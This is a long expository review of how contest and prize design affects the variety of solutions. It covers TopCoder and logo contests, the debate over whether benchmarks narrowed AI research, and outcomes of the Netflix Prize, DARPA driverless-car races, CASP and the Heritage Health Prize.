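*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects in 9,661 TopCoder contests. TopCoder gave the same problem to several virtual rooms at once, and people competed only within their own room. The rooms mostly held between 15 and 20 people, and their sizes varied largely because some people who had signed up didn't appear. Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score, typically 283, by about 5 points.

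The best score fell less than the average, as expected if each extra competitor is another chance at a very good answer. On problems that combined several areas, such as geometry and graph theory, additional competitors improved the best score. Boudreau and colleagues regard these problems as more uncertain because no standard method solves them. In one, competitors had to find the chance of scoring from the ideal position in a three-a-side basketball game. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 solved it, and one participant said that "almost everybody solved it differently". By contrast, a problem about building a bridge from playing cards needed only a well-known mathematical series, and 82 per cent of the submissions were correct.

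This suggests that variety depends heavily on the problem. A crowd will mostly use a method that everyone knows works, so adding entrants does little except discourage participants. People spread out without any special rule when nobody knows such a method. The study doesn't show whether this holds for contests with thousands of entrants, since its largest rooms had 20.

Discouragement also depends on skill. *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2013) studied 774 programming contests with random assignment and found that most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

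Rivals can also change how much risk a competitor takes. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied 122 contests to design a company's logo, with a typical prize of about $250. The client rated designs from one to five stars as they came in. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how closely each new design resembled the designer's own earlier ones.

A designer who received a first five-star rating usually followed it with a near copy of that design. This tendency was about half as strong if a rival also had five stars. Designers with a five-star design were most likely to submit something original and stay in the contest when exactly one rival also had five stars, and the chance was then 52 per cent. With three or more such rivals, nearly 70 per cent made one last submission and stopped.

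The likely reason is that original work is risky. Gross asked professional designers to rate the five-star logos again on a ten-point scale. They rated the original ones about half a standard deviation higher on average but disagreed about them more. A designer who is clearly ahead has no need to take that risk, and one who faces many equals may not think original work is worth the effort.

These figures measure whether designers repeat themselves, not whether they copy each other. Gross found no sign that designers imitated highly rated rivals. The site banned copying. Designers could also see each other's logos but not which ratings belonged to which logos, so they could not use the ratings to decide which logos to copy.

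### Paying people to be different

A prize can encourage variety. Suppose ten teams all use a method that has a 20 per cent chance of working, and each is equally likely to win if it does. Each team then has a 2 per cent chance of the prize. If one team switches to a different method with only a 10 per cent chance of working, it wins outright when its method works and the common one fails, which happens 8 per cent of the time. If both methods work, it has one chance in ten of winning, which brings its total chance to 8.2 per cent. Switching improves a team's chances unless the common method works more than about 53 per cent of the time.

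In other contests, a fixed prize leads competitors to choose similar designs. Suppose every possible design is a point on a line from 0 to 100, and the ideal design is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Two competitors each choose a point before anyone knows the ideal, and the closer one wins. If both choose 50, each wins half the time. If one moved to 40, that competitor would win only when the ideal was below 45, which is less than half the time. Both therefore stay at 50, and on average they miss the ideal by 25. The organiser would prefer them to choose 25 and 75, because the closer one would then miss by an average of only 12.5.

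The first example rewards a competitor for succeeding where everyone else fails, while the second pays the same for a narrow win as for a wide one. If the winner's payment in the second example were proportional to the margin of victory, 25 and 75 would become the stable choices, because neither competitor could gain by moving.

*Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) analyses this kind of problem. In its model, the best contest for the buyer lets each competitor ask for either a low price or a high one. A competitor can collect the high price if its design is far better than the other's, so it has a reason to try something different. This works only if the buyer can measure how much better one design is. Many benchmark scores are too noisy for that, as the gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard showed.

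An organiser can also divide the problem so that a competitor can win something by being best at one part of it. Kaggle winners often do this privately by combining several models that make different mistakes. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Diversified Ensembling*, built this into the rules of a contest in which 139 students in 45 teams predicted people's incomes from census data. All the teams worked on one shared model.

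A team submitted two things: a rule that picked out a group of people, such as women over 60, and a model for predicting that group's incomes. The organisers compared the new model with the shared one on hidden data and accepted it if

share of people in the group × reduction in error for that group > α

where α is a minimum improvement set in advance. A model that reduces the error by 50 units for a tenth of the population, for example, reduces the overall error by 5. The shared model then used the new predictions for that group and kept its old ones for everyone else. If an update made predictions worse for a group that an earlier team had improved, the program restored the better version for that group. Teams earned points in proportion to the reduction in overall error.

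Most teams specialised, and in different ways. Many defined their groups by race, sex or age, while others concentrated on education or disability. At the end, the top teams' own models had similar overall errors but made noticeably different predictions for many people, so a leaderboard showing only overall error would have made them look almost the same.

The shared model's squared error on the final test was 17,010.49, only about 0.01 per cent lower than the 17,012.32 of the best model built by a single team. One team tried small groups at first, then switched to improving predictions for everyone, and came fifth. It is also unclear how much of the variety came from the reward, because nobody ran the same contest under ordinary rules.

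Even here, the teams shared habits. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96 per cent of the time. Globus-Harris and colleagues attribute this to the students' course, which was largely about fairness in machine learning. No rule favoured choosing women over men, and the choice did not depend on seeing rivals' work.

### Which rules favour convergence

Several of an organiser's ordinary decisions affect how widely competitors search:

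| Decision | Favours convergence | Favours variety |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' solutions | Visible during the contest | Hidden until the end |
| Scores | Attached to solutions that others can read | Shown without the solutions |
| Prize | The same for a narrow win as for a wide one | Larger for a clear lead |
| What counts | One overall score | Improvement on any part of the problem |
| Entrants | People with similar training | People from different fields |

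The evidence for the effects of these rules is uneven. Only the TopCoder experiment compared groups that could see each other's solutions with groups that could not, and the claim about the prize's effect rests on theory.

Greater variety is also not always worth having. An organiser who wants a faster version of a well-understood program will probably do best with the rules on the left. The rules on the right make more sense when nobody knows which approach will work, or when the score poorly measures what the organiser wants, because if all the entrants converge on a flawed score, the organiser has no other approaches to choose from.

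On TopCoder, keeping solutions secret at first and sharing them later preserved nearly all the variety of the closed group, with 25 approaches compared with 27, and raised the best score from 71 to 83. The group that shared from the start still did better. A longer contest might favour the delay more, because competitors would have time to develop a promising but difficult approach before everyone could see the early leader's code.

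## Has competition over benchmarks narrowed AI research?

A whole field can converge much as the entrants in a single contest do, if all its researchers need good scores on the same tests. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that this has happened to AI research. In their account, US defence officials made shared tests the measure of merit in the 1980s. This helped a field that could not settle its arguments, but it also prepared the ground for what they call an "epistemic monoculture". Most AI researchers came to work on deep learning, which means training large neural networks, and to judge the results mainly by accuracy. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections.)

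The evidence that AI research has become narrower is better than the evidence that benchmarks helped to cause this.

### How scores became the measure of merit

In the early 1960s several American laboratories were building programs to read handwriting, and each tested its program on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman, a researcher at Bell Labs, and a colleague collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Highleyman later mailed copies to anyone who asked. One method that had recognised 78.4 per cent of characters in its inventors' own tests recognised only 19.6 per cent of Highleyman's. Bledsoe, one of the inventors, then trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first use of separate training and test sets. Highleyman warned that his data were incomplete and should serve only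 as a temporary standard.

Most AI research had no such standard. From the 1960s the defence agency DARPA gave millions of dollars a year to a few leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. They disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought it was logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought it arose from many simple parts interacting. They had no agreed way to test who was right. According to a history that Koch and Peterson cite, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness.

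By the mid-1980s AI researchers had delivered far less than they had promised, and money was scarce. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings that the team had not heard, and the most accurate program would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical model that the company BBN Technologies had trained on recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams competed.

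The practice spread to translation, document search and computer vision. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories began scoring their own systems every hour. At the main conferences, a record score eventually replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for publication.

Benchmarks did not make the field uniform at first. During the 1990s and 2000s researchers developed decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods, and each was popular for some years. Koch and Peterson give two reasons for this variety. No method was much more accurate than the rest with the data and computers of the time, and reviewers also valued qualities besides accuracy, such as simplicity and mathematical guarantees. Many papers contained a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out even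 if its final score was ordinary.

### The 2012 ImageNet challenge

Neural networks were out of fashion by the early 2000s. They were slow to train and needed a lot of trial and error, and nobody could guarantee that training would find the best solution. Then, in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, the neural network AlexNet had an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any other kind of program.

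AlexNet closely resembled LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet's creators could train a network of that size because they ran it on graphics chips made for video games. Andrew Ng and his students had already shown that these chips greatly speed up training. The network also needed a large set of training examples, and ImageNet supplied about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

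The number of papers on neural networks rose steeply from 2013. Koch and Peterson point out that similar trends were under way on other image collections and in language research, so the ImageNet contest was not the only reason. Still, most people remember its result as the turning point, and later improvements on ImageNet carried over to other pictures.

This history suggests that contests can do more than reinforce what researchers already believe. A reviewer who distrusted neural networks could easily have rejected a paper about their promise, but would have found it much harder to dismiss a 10-point gap between entrants tested on the same photographs. The speech contests of 1987 and 1988 likewise forced experts to take seriously a method that many of them looked down on.

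Both upsets also led to a new consensus. When an unfashionable method wins a contest, researchers have a good reason to try it and an equally good reason to drop other methods, especially if the winners have to publish how they did it.

A contest also rewards a method only once it is ahead. Suppose the standard method scores 80 and gains 1 point a year, while a neglected one scores 60 but would gain 5 points a year if people worked on it. The neglected method would take five years to catch up, and a researcher who needs a record score to publish cannot wait that long. Neural networks were ready for the 2012 contest only because a small group, including LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had kept working on them while they were unpopular.

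### Benchmarks, chips or money?

Koch and Peterson attribute the monoculture partly to career incentives. If a paper counts as important only when it reports a record score, the safest plan is to start from the method that holds the record and improve it slightly. The timing suggests that this incentive was not sufficient, because AI researchers competed on benchmarks for 25 years without settling on one method. Then, around 2012, suitable chips and labelled data became more available, and the method that came to dominate could exploit them better than others could.

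*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) discusses what the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the "hardware lottery", in which an idea may succeed because it happens to suit the available equipment. Success then attracts investment in more data and better equipment, which makes the idea even more attractive.

Much of that investment came from technology companies. Google and Facebook already had enormous amounts of data and computing power, and they hired several leading deep learning researchers. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas nobody can plan a breakthrough. That gives companies a reason to keep enlarging their networks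 even if they don't care about leaderboards.

Deep learning may have worked better, in which case most researchers would probably have switched to it under any system that let them see the results. But benchmarks determine what counts as better. A benchmark that scores only accuracy gives no credit to a program that needs far less data or makes decisions people can understand, though a reviewer in the 1990s might have preferred such a program even if it was slightly less accurate.

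Most plausibly, chips and data gave deep learning its lead, and benchmarks helped turn that lead into dominance. Koch and Peterson's history covers only one field, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. A proper test would compare fields that had the same equipment but judged research differently.

### How concentrated the field has become

Koch and Peterson's counts are less dramatic than the word "monoculture" suggests. They searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms linked to five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, but the number on the other approaches stayed roughly constant.

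They reply that constant output in a fast-growing field is a form of decline. If a field grows from 1,000 papers to 5,000 while the number on methods other than deep learning stays at 800, their share falls from 80 to 16 per cent. Those methods lose influence, but deep learning has not wiped them out, because researchers still publish as much about them as before.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured something different, the concentration of research on particular datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue, to follow 133 research communities, each working on a task such as face recognition. For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one:

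G = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use of a dataset)

After allowing for the size and age of the communities, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median community had reached 0.60 by 2020. The following example, with five datasets, shows what a change of about that size means:

| Gini | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C | Dataset D | Dataset E |
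|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 46% | 22% | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 56% | 20% | 16% | 4% | 4% |

The leading dataset gained ten points, and the others all lost a little. Concentration clearly increased, but other tests remained in use. The trend was weaker in language research.

Many communities also borrowed datasets that other communities had created for different tasks. In half of the computer vision communities, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 71.9 per cent of dataset use. Only 7.49 per cent of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all use, which gives them considerable influence over which problems other people work on.

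Koch and colleagues also give innocent reasons for the concentration on a few datasets. Researchers need to share a dataset to compare results, and some data, such as medical records, are expensive or hard to obtain. More importantly, researchers can still try many different methods on the same dataset, as they did with the same photographs in the years before AlexNet.

*LAND* (2026) gives more recent figures for neuromorphic computing, a small field that builds hardware and sensors inspired by the brain. The median paper over a ten-year period cited only one dataset, even though the field's researchers cite about 14 datasets for every new one released, a ratio that looks like healthy sharing.

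### More topics, and perhaps fewer methods

Klinger and colleagues looked at what AI papers are about. They collected papers posted online up to August 2020 and used a program to sort their vocabulary into more than 500 topics. They then measured diversity in three ways. One measure considered how evenly research was spread over the topics. Another considered how different the topics were from each other. The third combined the two, and is roughly the average distance between two topics picked at random, with popular topics more likely to come up:

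diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two topics, which is small if they often appear in the same papers.

On the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Some of the researchers' checks with other settings showed a slight decline after 2017. So the range of topics grew while deep learning was taking over.

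This does not refute Koch and Peterson, because papers on different topics can share the same basic method, as when neural networks are used both to read medical scans and to translate text. Researchers may have been studying a wider range of questions with fewer methods. Klinger and colleagues did find that topics linked to logic-based AI and to older statistical methods became relatively less common.

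They also found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research, even in samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on subjects such as language, online advertising and the efficient use of graphics chips, while universities did more work on health and ethics. This fits the idea that industry money narrows research, but research at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley also seemed unusually narrow for its volume. The estimates for those universities had wide margins of error.

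Kaggle's records are a more direct measure of methods. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) examined the code that competitors had shared since 2015 and 4,419 solution write-ups, mostly by winners and other high-ranking teams. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, dominated competition code from 2015 to 2017, and then LightGBM largely replaced it. Deep learning tools spread from about 2018, and transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, spread from 2020.

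Competitors do change tools over time. But the first of these changes was more a change of software than of method, because LightGBM also combines small decision trees.

Bönisch and Losaria conclude that competitors are not converging on a single dominant technology. They had a language model list every technology mentioned in the solutions and calculated the list's entropy, a measure of how evenly the mentions are spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was close to 1 for most competitions. They also converted entropy into an "effective number" of technologies, which was about 500 for 2021 and has generally increased.

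These numbers cannot support the conclusion. If ten teams all used the same main method and each also mentioned nine minor tools that no other team mentioned, the main method would account for 10 of the 100 mentions and 90 tools would have one mention each. Entropy on the 0-to-1 scale would be 0.97, and the effective number of technologies would be about 79, even though all ten teams did essentially the same thing. The study's actual count includes both standard training techniques and methods that teams tried without success. A better study would record each team's main approach, as the experts did for the TopCoder experiment on sharing code.

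### Researchers who distrust leaderboards

Orr and Kang compare AI research to a sport. Basketball teams need identical courts for their wins to be comparable, and AI researchers need a common dataset for the same reason. Once adopted, such a dataset is hard to replace. People forget the limitations that its creators warned about, as they did with Highleyman's, and a researcher who makes a better dataset must usually still report results on the old one. When Google introduced its Gemini models, it published scores on more than 50 benchmarks, and Orr and Kang expect such releases to influence which tests later developers have to use. Their historical cases explain how researchers came to rely on shared datasets, but do not measure how much other research this displaced.

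For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. All three language researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. The two who studied how people interact with computers felt no such pressure, and neither did the two who worked on computer systems and privacy, where reviewers care more about proofs. The pressure therefore seems to depend on a field's customs, even when researchers in different fields use the same AI models.

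At least one of the three language researchers did not respond by competing on scores, and deliberately looked for problems on which the leading models did badly, because new research was more likely to come from there. Language researchers reported the most pressure, but Koch and colleagues had found that concentration on datasets grew more slowly in language research than elsewhere. This is only a hint that pressure to compare scores need not reduce variety, because there were so few interviews and the two studies were several years apart.

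Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding is that researchers distrust leaderboards but still use them to roughly narrow down their options. They say all eight participants did this, but their tally is less clear. It lists only three who used leaderboards as a filter, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one estimated that 90 per cent of their model use came from recommendations. People who choose models this way could all end up using the same few even without leaderboards.

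### Less variety or worse research?

A narrow range of methods is not by itself a sign of bad research. AI research before 1987 was varied but made little progress. Rival schools pursued their own ideas for decades, and a demonstration on a toy problem could keep a school going whether or not its idea worked on harder ones. Deep learning reduced the variety, at least as a share of research, and progress became much faster. Koch and Peterson accept that the field's focus on commercial tasks has brought it closer to its original goal of general AI. Language models built with deep learning have since solved open problems in mathematics.

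The clearest harm is to goals that accuracy scores don't measure, such as understanding why a method works. In a 2017 speech accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to "alchemy" because researchers could make it work but could not explain why. LeCun angrily objected that preferring a weaker method because it has a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

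Both had a point, and which matters more depends on the purpose. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well that Koch and Peterson call the prediction task solved, but they add that biologists understand the folding process no better than before. A company designing a drug may need only the prediction, but a biologist who wants to know why proteins fold as they do still lacks an answer. A contest scored on predicted shapes doesn't reward looking for one.

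Klinger and colleagues argue that variety can also be valuable later, because alternatives provide a fallback if the dominant method turns out to have a serious flaw, and old ideas can become part of new ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, a much older technique for exploring possible moves.

Individual researchers have little reason to provide this kind of insurance. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers keep improving the dominant technology even though society would benefit if some of them maintained an alternative. The benefit of maintaining one goes mostly to other people and may come decades later. Benchmarks make an alternative even harder to choose, because a method that is 20 points behind gets no credit for its potential. A funder who wants work on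 such methods to continue has to pay for it without first requiring a record score.

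## When have competitions and prizes advanced research, and when have winning entries gone unused?

The sponsor of an inducement prize states a goal, lets entrants choose their own methods, and pays only after someone reaches it. A grant funder has to decide beforehand who is likely to succeed, and pays even if the work fails.

Prizes therefore suit sponsors who know what result they want but not how to achieve it or who could. The winner may be someone no grant committee would have considered. In INFORMS's *Predictive Modeling* (2012), Margit Zwemer of Kaggle describes a contest on mapping dark matter in which a glaciologist took less than a week to beat a benchmark that drew on more than ten years of physics research.

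Sponsors pay for more than the prize itself. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes one expert's guess that a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 or more to run, mostly for publicity and administration.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Entrants received about 100 million ratings of one to five stars. The score was the root mean squared error:

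RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Because errors are squared, one two-star mistake counts as much as four one-star mistakes. Cinematch scored 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that Netflix split the hidden ratings into a public and a private part. Kaggle later did the same.

Culliton, Tu and colleagues report in *Industry competitions* that a team beat Netflix's Cinematch within six days. After a year the leaders had improved on it by 8.43 per cent, and the remaining 1.6 points took almost two more years. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a merged team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567 on 26 July 2009. Twenty minutes later a rival team matched that score to four decimal places, but it lost because it had submitted later.

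People often say that Netflix never used the result, which is true only of the final entry. The leaders after the first year had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms. Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, writing as a Netflix employee, reports that the company took the best two and put them into service. One was a small neural network. The other, matrix factorisation, gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers and multiplies them in pairs:

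predicted rating = average + t₁f₁ + t₂f₂ + …

If a customer's liking for comedy, t₁, is 0.5 and the film's level of comedy, f₁, is 0.8, their product adds 0.4 stars. The program learns these numbers from past ratings, and they need not correspond to a recognisable trait like comedy.

Together the two algorithms had an error of about 0.88, 7 to 8 per cent lower than Cinematch's. The other 105 added about one percentage point of improvement. Netflix's engineers had to adapt the two algorithms to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to learn from new ones. The company was still using them in 2013. It also tested some methods from the winning entry, a blend of hundreds of models, but the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

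The rules encouraged such blends by requiring a 10 per cent improvement, with no credit for simplicity and no limit on how much computing power a program could use. Customers' ratings are also inconsistent, which limits how well anyone can predict them, and Amatriain notes that the prize threshold was fairly close to that limit.

Netflix's business had meanwhile changed with the launch of streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. In a company blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, Netflix explained that DVD customers chose films to watch days later, while streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately. Netflix could also now see whether people finished a film. Predicting star ratings had become a small part of deciding what to show them.

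Researchers outside Netflix arguably gained more from the contest than the company did. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) compares the contest with MovieLens 10M, a film-rating benchmark that researchers use in their papers. Contestants reran and improved one another's methods, because any method that lowered the error could help them win. Researchers who want to publish a new method have less reason to get the best out of an old one. The paper reports that when the older methods were run carefully on MovieLens 10M, those that had done best in the Netflix contest also did best there, which published comparisons had not shown.

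### Driverless vehicles in the desert

DARPA's first contest for driverless vehicles produced no winner. The US military was supposed to make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. According to *DARPA Grand Challenge*, the agency looked beyond its usual contractors for the first time in 45 years and offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started in March 2004 and none finished. DARPA's *Rules* promised no other prizes and no government contract, but provided for further contests if nobody won.

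The next contest, in October 2005, had a $2 million prize and attracted 195 teams. Live Science's *DARPA and Drone Cars* reports that five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's entry won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of about 19 miles an hour. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city, where vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions in moving traffic. Six of the eleven finalists finished (DARPA, 2014), and Carnegie Mellon University's team won a $2 million prize.

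A useless vehicle could not easily win these contests, because each entry had to perform the whole task in real time with whatever computers it could carry. The winners were still prototypes, and DARPA had not promised to buy any of them. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009, and other veterans of the contests joined him.

That project became Waymo. By September 2026, its driverless taxis were operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). They completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But this was almost two decades after the last race, and Google and later investors had paid for most of the work in between. The contests probably made driverless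 taxis arrive sooner by training people and showing that the task was possible. No one knows how much sooner, and DARPA itself concedes that the effects are hard to quantify. The military missed its own target for 2015.

### Predicting protein structures

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994 and offers no prize money. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The organisers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. They give entrants the sequence of amino acids and usually about three weeks to predict the shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score is

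GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the entrant placed within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. The organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

For about a decade, the best entrants' typical scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40. DeepMind's program AlphaFold raised this to nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020. Its median score across all the proteins that year was 92.4. DeepMind released the program in 2021. A free database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

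Biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions directly because CASP had scored how accurately entries predicted unpublished protein structures, which was what biologists wanted. Even so, the contest ran for 24 years before AlphaFold entered. DeepMind paid for the program and trained it on a public archive of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. CASP mainly contributed a test that biologists already trusted, so they had little reason to doubt the result.

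### The Heritage Health Prize

In 2011 the Californian healthcare company Heritage Provider Network launched a contest to predict how many days patients would spend in hospital the following year. It wanted to find people at risk and treat them before they needed hospital care. According to *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, the best entry after two years would win $3 million if it beat a set accuracy threshold and $500,000 if it did not.

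Nobody beat the error threshold of 0.40. In Hardt's simulated attack on the leaderboard, an error of 0.452 was enough for sixth place, so even the leaders were probably well short of the threshold. In June 2013 Heritage paid $500,000 to a team of former rivals called POWERDOT. Heritage Provider Network's *$3million Heritage Health Prize Challenge Continues* (2013) announced that the leading teams could keep competing for the $3 million with more data.

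Part of the difficulty was the data. Heritage had removed identifying details to protect patients' privacy, and one of its executives told Healthcare Informatics, for *Trying to Solve Preventable Readmissions with Predictive Analytics* (2013), that fuller data would allow better algorithms. The score also did not closely match the company's aim. It was a root mean squared error like Netflix's, but calculated on the logarithm of one plus the number of days in hospital. It therefore penalized predicting no stay for a patient who spent one day in hospital as much as predicting three days for a patient who spent seven, since ln(2/1) = ln(8/4). The seven-day patient matters far more to a company trying to save money. The score also did not distinguish a stay that earlier treatment could have prevented from a planned operation.

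In 2011, Heritage Provider Network promised to use a successful algorithm in patient care. In statements two years later, it said it hoped to apply the algorithms to all 700,000 of its members, but it did not report using them.

### What separated the four

| Contest | Did the score match the need? | Did running cost count? | Who carried the work on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | At first, until streaming changed the need | No | Netflix, for two early algorithms |
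| DARPA challenges | Closely, for a prototype | Indirectly, since a vehicle had to carry its computers | Google and others |
| CASP | Very closely | Only through the deadline | DeepMind and biologists |
| Heritage Health Prize | Loosely | No | Heritage had promised to, but nobody reached the target |

A good match between what a contest scored and what users needed seems to have mattered most. Heritage's own doctors were willing to use an algorithm, but no entry met its standard. DARPA had promised no contract, but the vehicles' performance persuaded others to invest. Netflix left one entry unused but adopted two algorithms from an earlier one because of the difference in running cost. These four famous contests cannot establish a rule, though, because they also differed in difficulty, and the list would leave out a contest that produced nothing and attracted no attention.

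Organisers can limit how much computing entrants use. In a 2023 contest that Culliton and colleagues describe, entrants had to adapt a language model in under 24 hours on one graphics processor. The top teams won mostly by choosing training data carefully, which other people could copy with few resources. However, this rule limited the computing used for training, and a sponsor like Netflix would have needed a limit on the computing used for each prediction.

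### What larger studies have found

Kudymowa and colleagues looked for quantitative evidence that prizes increase innovation and found very little. Economists have mostly studied prizes as a replacement for patents, while most modern prizes exist alongside patents. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a given prize, and many writers rely on misleading historical anecdotes.

The review found only one study that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself. It covered almost 2,000 awards by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939, and in one analysis each additional medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents. The reviewers trust the direction of this effect but doubt that findings about Victorian farm machinery apply well to modern prizes. Another study followed scientists who had entered DARPA's 2005 race. Over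 the next ten years, their number of different co-authors per year rose by 31 per cent relative to that of similar researchers who had not entered. This is consistent with the race having built a community, but it doesn't show that the entrants made more discoveries.

In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) compared two ways of dividing prize money. With the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, they ran a 54-hour contest in Mexico to design software that would help small clinics share expensive equipment. They randomly assigned 132 entrants, some of them teams, to two groups, each with $15,000 in prizes. One group's prize money all went to the best entry, while the other's was split among the top ten, from $6,000 for first place down to $600. The judges did not know which group an entry came from.

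About a third of entrants in each group submitted something, and overall quality did not differ significantly between the groups. But the judges ranked entries from the single-prize group higher for novelty, with an average of 3.21 compared with 2.61 (p = 0.042). The researchers had expected this because only an outstanding entry could win the single prize, which gave entrants little reason to play safe.

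With just 42 entries, the true difference could be close to zero or more than a full point. The evidence is too thin to support Graff Zivin and Lyons's further conclusion that the single prize affected teams much more than individuals. The difference in novelty was 0.66 for teams and 0.39 for individuals, and the gap between the two is only about half its standard error. A single prize may also work less well when contests repeat. The Rethink Priorities review cites a study in which entrants who had won nothing in a single-prize contest put in less effort the next time.

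CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 814 competitions that the US government held between 2010 and 2020. Their prizes totalled about $243 million, or roughly $300,000 per competition. Over the same period the government spent more than $1.3 trillion on research and development, so prizes made up less than 2 cents of every $100. CSET argues that agencies should run more contests on AI, particularly on security and trustworthiness. It says contests benefit from prizes in proportion to the work, a quick route from winning to a government purchase, and contact between entrants and officials.

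The second point fits the Netflix Prize, where the final entry did not go into service despite its accurate predictions. But a catalogue of competitions cannot show that grants would have achieved less with the same money. The tiny share of spending could mean that agencies are missing an opportunity, or that few of their problems have a clear enough test of success.

### Duplicated effort, unpaid work and easy scores

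The economic historian Zorina Khan objects to prizes because the sponsor pays for one solution while many losers spend time and money on work that nobody uses. Rethink Priorities found estimates of entrants' spending that ranged from 2 to 50 times the prize. Its best guess for an average large prize is 2 to 10 times, but it had not checked the underlying figures and suspects that researchers mostly study successful prizes.

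Defenders count this spending as a benefit because it draws private money into a problem. They add that losers learn from the attempt and may sell what they have built. Whether the effort is wasted depends on what the losers tried. When fifteen different vehicles fail in a desert, researchers learn fifteen things that don't work. They learn much less when thousands of people make small adjustments to the same film-rating model, although that repetition helped settle which methods were reliable.

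Sponsors sometimes say openly that contest labour is cheap. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* quotes Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, as saying that "you're getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour". Even the team that won the first annual progress prize received $50,000 for more than 2,000 hours of work, or less than $25 an hour. In the Heritage contest, an eight-person team submitted predictions every day for 444 days and finished 14th, as its leader recounts in *Predictions of Days In Hospital from Previous Years' Insurance Claims*.

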